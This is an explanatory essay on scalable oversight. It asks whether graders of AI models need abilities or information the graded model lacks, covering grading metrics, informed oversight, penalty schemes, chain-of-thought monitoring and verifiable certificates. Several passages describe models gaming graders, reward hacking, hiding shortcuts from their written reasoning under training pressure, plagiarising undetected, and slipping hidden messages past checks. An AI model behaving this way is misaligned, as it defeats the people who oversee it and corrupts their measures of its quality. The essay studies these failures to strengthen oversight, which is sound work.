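# Whether graders need capabilities or information the graded model lacks

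## What a grader does and the kinds of advantage it can have

A grader is anything that scores an AI model's answers. It can be a person who reads an essay, a short program that compares a number with an answer key, or a second model that reads the answer and returns a verdict. A person or language model that grades by reading and reasoning is also called a judge, and the model whose answers are scored is the graded model. Developers learn most of what they know about their models' quality from graders, which also supply much of the signal used in training. Grading may get harder as models improve, because their errors can become too subtle for someone who could once spot them. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as enabling evaluators to check models more capable than themselves.

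### What the score is for

The most familiar use of a grader is testing. A developer gives the model a set of tasks, the grader scores each attempt, and the model's result is the share that pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it tends to fail valid answers in an unexpected form. Models can handle free-form text, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human verdicts. Human experts set the standard for both, but they are slow and expensive.

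What the grader looks at also matters. A flight-booking agent (a model that acts through software tools) may finish by writing that it has booked the flight. A grader that reads only this message can't check whether the reservation exists, but one that queries the booking database can. Even then, the test may define success incorrectly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed one booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

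A developer can also use a grader to choose among answers, by having the model try again until the grader accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that with unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the final answers approaches the grader's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are right. The improvement therefore approaches the grader's precision minus the model's accuracy on its own. They tested this formula on 144 pairings of a graded model with a grading model, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and it predicted the actual improvement better at ten attempts than at three. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) points out that when there are many candidates, a grader can reject good ones as long as the answers it accepts are reliable.

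Then there is training. In reinforcement learning, the grader's score becomes a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reduce the loop to sampling an answer, verifying it and updating the model. Here is how one common version goes:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, say eight.
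2. The grader gives each a reward of 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). Suppose it accepts three.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, 0.375, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.48. Each accepted answer ends up with roughly +1.29 and each rejected one with −0.77.
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the answers with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely, and the loop starts again with another question.

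If the grader accepts all eight or rejects all eight, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with a known solution or running software tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

None of those four steps involves checking whether an answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in training, notes that the algorithm amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers. A grading mistake therefore does more harm in training than in testing or selection. It distorts a test score or lets a bad answer through selection, but in training it changes the model that writes the next answers to be graded.

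### What a grader can have that the model lacks

An advantage, in what follows, is anything that helps the grader assess an answer and that the graded model did not have when it wrote the answer. The candidates are quite different from one another:

- The answer: a teacher marks homework with the key from the back of the textbook.
- Tools: a surveyor holds a moisture meter to a wall that the seller described as dry.
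- Computation: a spreadsheet re-adds ten thousand receipts to check a total that somebody estimated from a handful.
- Time: an editor spends a week on an article that the reporter wrote in an afternoon.
- Greater ability: a chess master looks over a beginner's game.
- Sight of the model's reasoning: a teacher makes pupils show their working, and finds two errors that happened to cancel out.
- Help from an opposing model: a juror who knows nothing about ballistics hears the other side's expert take the first expert's testimony apart. Debate, in which two models argue before a judge, builds on this.

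Seeing the model's reasoning doesn't fit the definition of an advantage well, because the model had that reasoning while it was writing. Reading the reasoning helps a grader do better than it would with only the answer, but doesn't give it an advantage over the model.

Access to the correct answer is the advantage whose effect is easiest to measure. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had language models rate, from 1 to 5, answers that the experimenters already knew to be right or wrong. Judges given the correct answer rated right answers 4.90 on average and wrong ones 1.60. That gap of 3.30 points was more than double the gap when the same judges did not have the correct answer. The difference is large enough that *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) does not rank graders with different access to the answer on the same leaderboard, arguing that they are solving different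 problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) arranges degrees of access as a ladder. On one rung, a grader sees the problem and the model's complete reasoning. On the next, it also sees the reference answer (the answer that the test's makers accept as correct), presented as an unverified candidate.

Time may be the item on the list that most often limits graders in practice. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could understand almost any single action of a near-future AI system if they spent long enough on it. For example, if a model submits a change to a large program, a reviewer who read the surrounding code, the tests and the full record of the model's work could probably tell whether the change adds a security hole. But the model submits a great many changes, and nobody will spend anything close to the whole project's budget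 on reviewing one of them. On this view, the relevant quantity is how much checking people can do in a given amount of time.

The graded model can also have the advantage. Experimenters who study oversight usually arrange this because they want to imitate a future in which models are more capable than the people checking them. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes the usual ways of doing it. Some experimenters create an information gap by hiding a text from the judge. Others create a capability gap by pairing a small judge with a larger model, or by letting only the graded side reason at length. The paper's own experiment gave a calculator to the models arguing about grade-school maths problems but not to the judge.

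Having an advantage does not always help a grader. In one of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, people judged a system's answers and then researched the questions online. The research made them more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong.

### Accuracy and relative ability

A grader's accuracy is a separate matter from whether it is more capable or better informed than the model it grades. People often confuse the two because a strong grader is often accurate, but a grader can be accurate without having any advantage over the model, or have an advantage and still be inaccurate.

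A program that compares a final answer with a key cannot solve a single problem, so it has far less mathematical ability than the model it grades. But the key gives it information the model lacks, and that information is enough for grading. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, such programs reach a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics questions. They accept between 86% and 93% of correct answers on average, and their typical mistake is to reject a correct answer written in an unfamiliar notation.

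*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite case. Fifteen language models graded one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. An accuracy figure for a grader is therefore incomplete without the name of the model that wrote the answers.

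### Measuring a grader

Two rates describe a grader that only accepts or rejects answers. The true positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect grader has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%, while a grader that flips a coin has 50% for both.

Counting a grader's correct verdicts can mislead, because the count depends on how common right answers are. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example from safety testing in which 8.3% of a model's responses broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless responses. A rival caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The rival had the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, although it missed far more violations. A judge that never flagged anything would score higher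 than both, at nearly 92%. They recommend subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and is higher here for the judge that caught more violations, 0.61 to 0.49.

Two other measures are common in the research. Many graders give a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose a pass mark. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance over every possible pass mark. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Matthews correlation coefficient compares the grader's verdicts with the truth at one fixed pass mark, and runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (chance) to +1 (always right). Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the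 ROC AUC*, prefer the Matthews coefficient because a high AUC doesn't guarantee high precision, whereas a grader gets a high Matthews coefficient only if it accepts most right answers, rejects most wrong ones, and is usually correct both when it accepts and when it rejects.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its grader accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which makes 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted answers are right. Now suppose training teaches the model to write its wrong answers more convincingly, so that the grader accepts 80% of them, but the model still gets only 60 questions right.

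| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Pass rate according to the grader | 62% | 86% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 87% | 63% |
| True minus false positive rate | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.71 | 0.14 |

A developer who watches the pass rate sees a 24-point improvement, although the model has not improved. Filtering with the grader used to raise accuracy 27 points above the model's own, and now raises it by 3.

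Statistics can correct some of this error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate from the reported pass rate, then dividing by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Before the change, this gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 60%, which is correct. But a developer who uses the old error rates after the change gets (0.86 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 94%, which is further from the truth than the raw score. The correction works only if the grader's error rates are measured again on the model's current answers.

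*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, the developer cannot find the problem in the training data instead. The complete record of training, with every question, answer, verdict and parameter change, looks exactly the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, because correctness affects training only through the grader's verdict. Somebody has to check at least some of the accepted answers by other means, so whoever audits the grader must have an advantage that the grader lacked.

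How realistic the jump from 20% to 80% is depends on where the grader's accuracy comes from. Fluent prose might greatly improve a wrong answer's chances with a grader that judges by reading, but it can't get a wrong number past a grader that has an answer key. Judge exploitation is when a model learns to win approval without giving better answers. A grader can also pass wrong answers without any persuasion. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks had tests that passed at least one wrong program. Such tests pass the same wrong program every time it appears.

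### Two simple answers

Zhou and colleagues describe two simple answers to the questions of whether a grader must have something the graded model lacks, and what the grader's verdict is worth once the model has it too.

One view is that a grader must be more capable than the model it grades. Developers often choose the strongest available model as the grader, assuming that a model that is better at solving a problem is also better at judging solutions to it. If grading depends only on this advantage, it gets worse as the graded model catches up, and fails at about the point where the two are equally capable.

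The other kind of advantage is that checking is easier than solving, so the grader doesn't need capabilities or information the model lacks. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply 89 by 97 can confirm them. If most tasks are like this, a grader can catch the model's mistakes even if it is no better than the model, or much worse.

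## Why a more capable grader can still miss what the graded model knows

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a grader needs more than greater ability, because it can be better than the model at every task and still not know something the model knew when it wrote its answer. He named this the informed oversight problem.

One of his examples is plagiarism, which William Saunders discusses in detail in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. A model with access to a large library writes a critical essay that is supposed to be original. The grader may be a much better critic, but it has time to look at only a few of the books, while the model knows which ones it used. If the model copies a brilliant essay from a book the grader hasn't checked, the grader gives it a high score, and training makes copying more likely.

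### Which errors matter

Not every grading error causes this trouble. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Informed oversight*, a model that pursues the grader's score is also pursuing the true worth of its answer, as well as it can, if the score is an "efficient" estimate of that worth relative to the model. An estimate is efficient in this sense if the model has no information that would let it predict the grader's mistakes.

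Suppose a grader overrates some essays by two points and underrates others by two, and the model can't tell which are which. The model still does best by writing the best essay it can. Now suppose the model knows that copied essays score 9 but deserve 2. It can copy one and score seven points more than the essay deserves, even if the grader judges every other kind of essay well.

Christiano later restated the requirement more strongly, saying that the grader must know everything the model knows that bears on its choice. Seeing everything the model sees isn't enough. In his example, a model defends a computer network, and the grader can observe every bit that crosses the network's boundary. The grader learns almost nothing from those bits unless it understands what they do. If it gives a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack, an action that leaves an attack unnoticed gets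 the same reward as one that prevents it.

Training adjusts the graded model's parameters over a huge number of examples, so the model can learn regularities that nobody wrote down. A grader with access to the same examples may not learn the same regularities. Christiano did not think the grader had to understand every detail of how the model works, though. Linear regression, for example, fits a straight line to data faster than a person could by hand, but it probably doesn't know anything the person doesn't.

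Giving a low score to any action the grader can't understand would remove much of the danger, but also some of the model's value. A model trained this way would never take actions that work for reasons that are very hard to discover. The grader could relax the rule and accept actions of a kind that has worked before. But it would then be relying again on results that look good to it, and the model may have information about why this case is different.

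### Sudoku, hidden messages and one-way functions

In one of Arbital's examples, the model has to submit part of a valid Sudoku solution. A newspaper Sudoku has only one solution, so a strong grader could solve the puzzle and compare. But if the puzzle is much larger and has a great many solutions, the model can find one and submit some of its cells. The grader can find other solutions, but most of them won't match the model's cells, and a mismatch doesn't show that the model is wrong.

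Checking for repeated digits doesn't show whether a partly filled Sudoku can be completed. In a four-by-four grid, the top row might begin 1, 2, 3, with a 4 directly below the empty last cell. No digit repeats in any row, column or box, but no digit fits in the empty cell, because 1, 2 and 3 are already in its row and 4 is in its column. The dead end is easy to spot in a grid this small, but in a huge one finding it may take a very long search.

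Another example uses a one-way function, which is quick to compute but impractical to reverse. SHA-256, a standard one, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. The task is to produce a string that SHA-256 gives for some input beginning with the bits 111. The model picks such an input, runs the function and submits the result in a fraction of a second. The grader sees only the result, so it has to search for an input that produces it. If the input is 128 bits long, 125 bits are unknown, which leaves about 4 × 10³⁷ candidates. A grader that tests a trillion candidates a second would need more than a billion billion years to try them all, and one a million times faster would still need more than a trillion years.

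Arbital also reverses this example, so that the grader wants a string that does *not* come from any short input beginning with 111. The grader can't tell whether a model honestly generated random bits or dishonestly ran the function. Similarly, a grader that wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages can't tell whether it got them if it has no way to detect the messages.

A comment on the Arbital entry points out that these cases differ in what the model could prove if it wanted to:

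| What the grader wants | Proof that an answer is good | Proof that an answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a valid Sudoku solution | The rest of the solution | Usually no short one |
| A string made from an input beginning with 111 | The input | Usually no short one |
| A string not made from such an input | No short one | The input |
| A picture with no hidden message | No short one | The message and how to read it |

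The grader can withhold all marks for the Sudoku until the model shows the rest of the grid. This doesn't disadvantage an honest model, which already has the rest. The grader then only has to check a finished grid, which is far easier than completing one.

No such rule works for the pictures. Neither a clean picture nor one with a message comes with proof, so the grader has to score them alike, which gives the model no reason to leave messages out. The only proof that could tell the pictures apart counts against the model's own answer, so the model would lose marks by showing it.

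For the random string, the grader could require the model to generate its bits by a provably random process. Arbital expresses doubt that this would work for very different problems, and it is hard to see how it could, since essays and computer programs aren't meant to be random.

Much real work involves both kinds of question. A model that changes a program can run it to show that the new feature works, but has no comparably short way to show that the change does nothing else.

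### Asking for explanations

The Sudoku case suggests a general remedy, which is to have the model explain its answer and add a bonus to the grader's score for how informative the explanation is. Saunders describes a problem with this in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. Suppose an answer looks as if it deserves 8 but really deserves 2, and a good explanation earns a bonus of 3. A model that explains the flaw gets 2 + 3 = 5, while a model that doesn't mention it gets 8. The bonus also gives the model an incentive to choose answers that are easy to explain, whether or not they are good.

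Saunders proposes that the grader score the answer *before* reading the new explanation, but use every explanation it has read in the past. The grader gives the bonus only for information it didn't already have. The model with the flawed answer now does best by confessing, because it gets 8 for the answer and a bonus of 3, for a total of 11. The next time the model tries the same trick, the grader recognises it and gives 2, with no bonus. Since each answer is a separate training episode, the model gains nothing by saving the trick for later.

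This is a clever change to the incentives, but it depends on the explanations generalising. An explanation that exposes one copied essay but doesn't help the grader with the next is of little use, and Saunders concedes that the scheme doesn't help with deceptions that nobody can explain in a general way. Training would also be harder, because each kind of explanation earns its bonus only once. More worryingly, he says that deceiving a grader may be easier to learn than explaining the deception clearly, so there could be a period when the model can deceive the grader but can't yet explain how, and the grader could not detect that anything was wrong.

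### Large penalties for rare detections

In *Improbable Oversight*, Saunders accepts that the grader will usually miss a forbidden answer and makes up for it with a large punishment. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued that punishments should be larger when they are less certain.

Let R be the reward that a forbidden answer earns when the grader misses it, p the probability that the grader catches it, and F the penalty if it does. The expected reward for a forbidden answer is

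(1 − p)R − pF,

which is below zero whenever

F > R(1 − p)/p.

Suppose the library has a million books and the grader reads ten of them, chosen at random, alongside each essay. It recognises copying only if the copied book is among those ten. The chance of that is 1 in 100,000, so if an undetected copy earns a reward of 1, the penalty for a detected copy has to exceed 99,999 to make the expected reward for copying lower than that of any honest essay that earns zero or more.

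The inequality is correct, but Saunders assumes that the model can correctly work out how the reward operates. A model that learns only from the rewards it receives could copy a thousand essays and still have a 99% chance of never receiving the penalty.

Another problem is that the training loop from the previous section divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight essays draws the penalty and the other seven earn equal rewards, the penalised essay ends up with −2.65, whether the penalty was ten points or ten million. Saunders's scheme relies on the size of the penalty to compensate for its rarity, so a developer who wanted to use it would need a different algorithm.

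The penalties also distort the behaviour of a model that does understand them. Saunders imagines a model that can't read the whole library either and tries to avoid plagiarising by accident. It would choose to write about an obscure blog post over Shakespeare, since so many books on Shakespeare might contain something similar. It would also favour answers that the grader would be least likely to catch if they were forbidden, which is the opposite of what the grader needs. Setting the penalty according to the estimated probability of detection would remove some of this distortion, but he acknowledges that the exact probability is not easy to work out.

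For the one-way function, the scheme works only in theory. A grader could guess a single 125-bit input at random, which would give it a nonzero chance of catching a dishonest model, as the inequality requires. But the penalty would have to be about 4 × 10³⁷, and no model would ever receive it.

### Making the grader bigger

Christiano's own approach was to build a grader that knows more. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and passing them to many copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new model to do what the whole team did, and repeat the process with the new model as the assistant. *Towards formalizing universality* defines the property that such a team would need, "ascription universality", as being better informed than any particular simpler computation. Suppose a grader has this property with respect to the model it grades.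 The model chose one answer over another because the grader would score it higher, and the grader scored it higher because it judged the answer to be better. Since the model has no relevant information that the grader lacks, nobody has grounds to trust the model over the grader.

It is an open question whether any team of graders can understand everything the graded model knows. Some kinds of reasoning may work and still be impossible for people to understand, however many of them share the job. If so, a model that uses such reasoning will know things its grader does not.

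The method has practical drawbacks too. If a grader costs ten times as much to run as the model, it must grade fewer than one in ten of the model's answers for grading to remain the smaller expense. A large team is also vulnerable to manipulation, since a misleading input that corrupts one assistant can spread to the others. Christiano suggested showing each assistant only very small inputs. He guessed that limiting the possible inputs to 10⁸ would probably be safe, which is roughly enough for two words from a vocabulary of 10,000. But people translate a sentence partly with knowledge that they can't put into words and can use only when they see the whole sentence, so an assistant that sees two words at a time can't use it.

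Size alone would not help with the one-way function, because no practical team of assistants can search 10³⁷ inputs. A grader that could watch the model at work would not need to search, since it would see the model choose the input.

### Reading the model's reasoning

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more optimistic than Christiano about capable graders. It argues that overseeing systems less smart than humans "should not be that hard", because a person can read a transcript of what the system did and judge directly whether anything in it is wrong. This depends on what the transcript records. If it lists the books that the model opened, the grader can compare them with the essay, and the plagiarism problem mostly disappears. This can be consistent with Christiano's argument, because his problem concerns whatever the model knew that isn't in the transcript, or that is there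 in a form the grader can't interpret.

Arbital considers letting the grader see the model's thought process, but objects that the grader would have to understand something about how the model works internally. Current language models make this easier because they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text could help a weak grader as much as a strong one. If it contains the input to the one-way function, the grader only has to run the function once.

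Outside training, developers already typically rely on one advanced model to review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

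Reading gives the grader the model's knowledge only if the model writes it down. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A misleading account of the model's actions does less damage if the actions themselves reveal the problem.

Training can make the written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes on the forum LessWrong. To estimate what happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning itself, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. It looked at how often the model took shortcuts, meaning reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task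 properly. Over the course of training:

- words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who tracked only the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the 26% increase is a fair measure of the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Google also examined a comparable run after the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the change in the first run. Reading the reasoning remained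 useful even at the end of the first run, because the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, but a grader that relied on the reasoning would have missed the rest.

A model may also leave out reasoning because it doesn't need to write it down. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), AISI drew on 25 interviews with experts to consider how oversight might deteriorate. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported AISI's own tests of new models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

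凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models that AISI had tested earlier, the limit was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A grader can count on seeing the working only when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without it, and far fewer problems are now that hard.

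AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the result doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary use. Cheng notes that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

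## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

A grader that can directly check an answer, such as the factors of 8,633, does not need to see how the model found it. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail when such checks are possible, and their results are the strongest argument that a grader needs no advantage over the model it grades.

### Certificates

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once. With 30 towns there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible orders, and although good algorithms skip most of them, no known method for deciding whether such a trip exists is fast on every map. But if someone supplies a route, the grader only has to confirm that each town appears once and that a road joins each of the 30 consecutive pairs. The route is a certificate, meaning evidence that makes a claim quick to check.

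The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems that have certificates of this kind. A problem is in NP if there is a checking program V such that, for every question x,

the answer to x is yes ⟺ there is a certificate w for which V(x, w) accepts.

Both the length of w and the running time of V must grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x, such as its square or cube.

The condition also means that if the answer is no, V rejects every certificate, even one written by a model far more capable than anyone who uses V. The grader's false positive rate is therefore zero, however much the model improves.

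The definition of NP only guarantees certificates for yes answers. A route proves that a map has a round trip, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every map without a round trip. The definition also doesn't guarantee that certificates are hard to find. Most computer scientists believe they are for some problems in NP (the conjecture that P ≠ NP), but even if they are right, the hard cases might be unusual.

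### Two mathematical results from 2026

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point, and wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map has an inverse near that point. As Terence Tao sets it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map has an inverse.

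In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual post on X, which Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable. In one form, the map turns x, y and z into

- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), so it can't have an inverse. Checking those two points by hand requires only school algebra. Checking the determinant takes a page or two of algebra, or a moment on a computer, and *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code for verifying the counterexample. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently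 verifies the map in the proof-checking program Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, could not have a certificate this short. A single counterexample might have refuted it, but confirming it takes a proof. Alpöge found one with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines long, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Someone reading a line every second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

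Lean's kernel checks proofs by applying fixed logical rules, which takes no mathematical talent. Lean's website describes a project, Tau Ceti, in which AI contributors write and review the mathematics and the kernel checks the proofs.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem. The kernel would accept a correct proof of a different theorem, and it can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The risk is smaller if other people have written the statement independently. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, wrote one for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Their statement is in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so anyone who checks a Lean proof of the hypothesis can compare the statement it proves with theirs.

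In both cases, the form of the answer gives the grader an advantage. The Jacobian map includes two points that anyone can test. A long proof in ordinary mathematical prose needs expert readers, but a simple program can check a Lean proof because it breaks the argument into very small steps.

### Questions the model cannot foresee

A grader can also check answers by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a prover that may have unlimited computing power, and chooses some of its questions at random. The verifier should nearly always accept a true claim and, whatever the prover does, rarely accept a false one.

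Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large grids of numbers (matrices), A and B, and gives the result as C. If each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, repeating the multiplication by the school method takes a billion small multiplications. A much cheaper test, named after Rūsiņš Freivalds, goes like this:

1. The grader picks a random column r of 1,000 zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, and then A by the result.
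3. It multiplies C by r and compares the two columns. If they differ, C is wrong.

This test takes about 3 million multiplications, and a wrong C fails it at least half the time. If C has an error in its seventh column, changing the seventh entry of r changes the difference between the two results, so the results can match for at most one of the two versions of r. A wrong C has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 independent tests, which together take 60 million multiplications, still far fewer than a billion.

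The guarantee disappears if the model knows r in advance. If r has a zero in its seventh place, the model can fill the seventh column of C with arbitrary numbers and still pass. So the grader does need information the model lacks, but it can easily generate that information by tossing coins to choose r after the model has committed to an answer.

A grader that tosses coins can even check claims for which nobody knows a short proof. Suppose a model claims that two networks have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The grader secretly tosses a coin to pick one network, shuffles its labels and asks the model which one it was. If the structures differ, a powerful enough model can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled network contains no clue, and the model has a one in two chance of being right. Twenty correct answers in a row are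 strong evidence that the structures differ, even though the grader couldn't have answered any of the questions without knowing which network it had picked.

Random questions don't always save work. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider an organiser who checks a conference schedule by picking one of its requirements at random. If there are 50 requirements and the schedule violates one, each check has a 2% chance of finding the conflict. It would take 149 independent checks to find it with 95% probability, so the organiser should just check all 50. Random questions help when one false claim causes errors in many places. For example, a wrong entry in C causes an error for half of the columns r that the grader might choose. In the early 1990s computer scientists proved that every NP certificate can be rewritten in a longer form with this property,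 so that a verifier can detect a false claim by reading a handful of randomly chosen symbols. This result, the PCP theorem, applies only to claims that somebody has already stated formally.

People also make mistakes when checking, which the classical theory ignores. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees that account for these mistakes. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If a person does each check correctly 98% of the time, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives 20 checks is only 67%, even if the model answers every question well. Smaller checks can still be worthwhile if they are easier to do. In their example, which relies on assumptions about how demanding each task is, five random checks of a matrix product met the error targets, but doing the multiplication directly with the same total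 effort did not.

The guarantees also depend on knowing the chance that each check exposes a false claim, however the model replies. That chance isn't known when the check is asking a model to clarify its argument, so Zhang and colleagues don't count clarifications as evidence. When they replaced the person with a second language model and used difficult exam questions, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Debate turns the interactive proof into a game between two provers that have an incentive to expose each other's errors.

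### The generation-verification gap

Most language models that grade by reading don't run a checking program or use a protocol of this kind. They may still be better at recognising correct answers than at producing them, and the size of that advantage is called the generation-verification gap.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, define it with two quantities. Let G be the probability that the model produces the right answer, averaged over the questions. Let α be the share of candidate answers that are wrong. Then the model's accuracy as a grader is

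V = (1 − α) × (share of right answers it accepts) + α × (share of wrong answers it rejects).

When the candidates are the model's own answers, α = 1 − G, and the gap is V − G.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, as a grader, accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects 70% of the wrong ones. Its grading accuracy is V = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74, a gap of 34 points over its answering accuracy. But a grader that rejected every answer would have V = 0.60 and a gap of 20 points without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore measure grading in their main experiments against the best score available to a grader that always gives the same verdict. The model in the example beats that baseline by 14 points.

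They distinguish three kinds of gap. The first is computational, as in NP problems. The second is aesthetic, as when people can recognise great writing but can't produce it. Their experiments concern the third, which is factual and resembles the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list.

They fine-tuned eight open models, from four families, on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. The models consistently learned to verify a fact reliably before they could produce it, though this gap usually closed with more training. Training on unrelated facts then reopened it, because the ability to produce the old facts collapsed while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

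The same pattern appeared in models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families. The researchers asked them about share-index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers between 2002 and 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify facts with very little coverage in the training data. They could verify but not produce facts with more coverage, and could do both when coverage was plentiful. For facts, then, the gap between verifying and producing exists only at intermediate coverage, so a grader can't count on it for any particular question.

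In another of their experiments, they replaced the original answer with a new one in all the training sentences. The models then produced only the new answer, but as graders they accepted both. A model used as a grader could therefore approve an outdated answer that it would no longer give itself.

Can a model learn to check without learning to solve at all? Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that it can, even for a kind of grader where this seems unlikely. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it:

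r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π is the language model after training, π₀ is the same model before training, and β is a constant. To score right answers highly, the model has to become more likely to write them, so it seems a good grader of this kind must also become a good solver.

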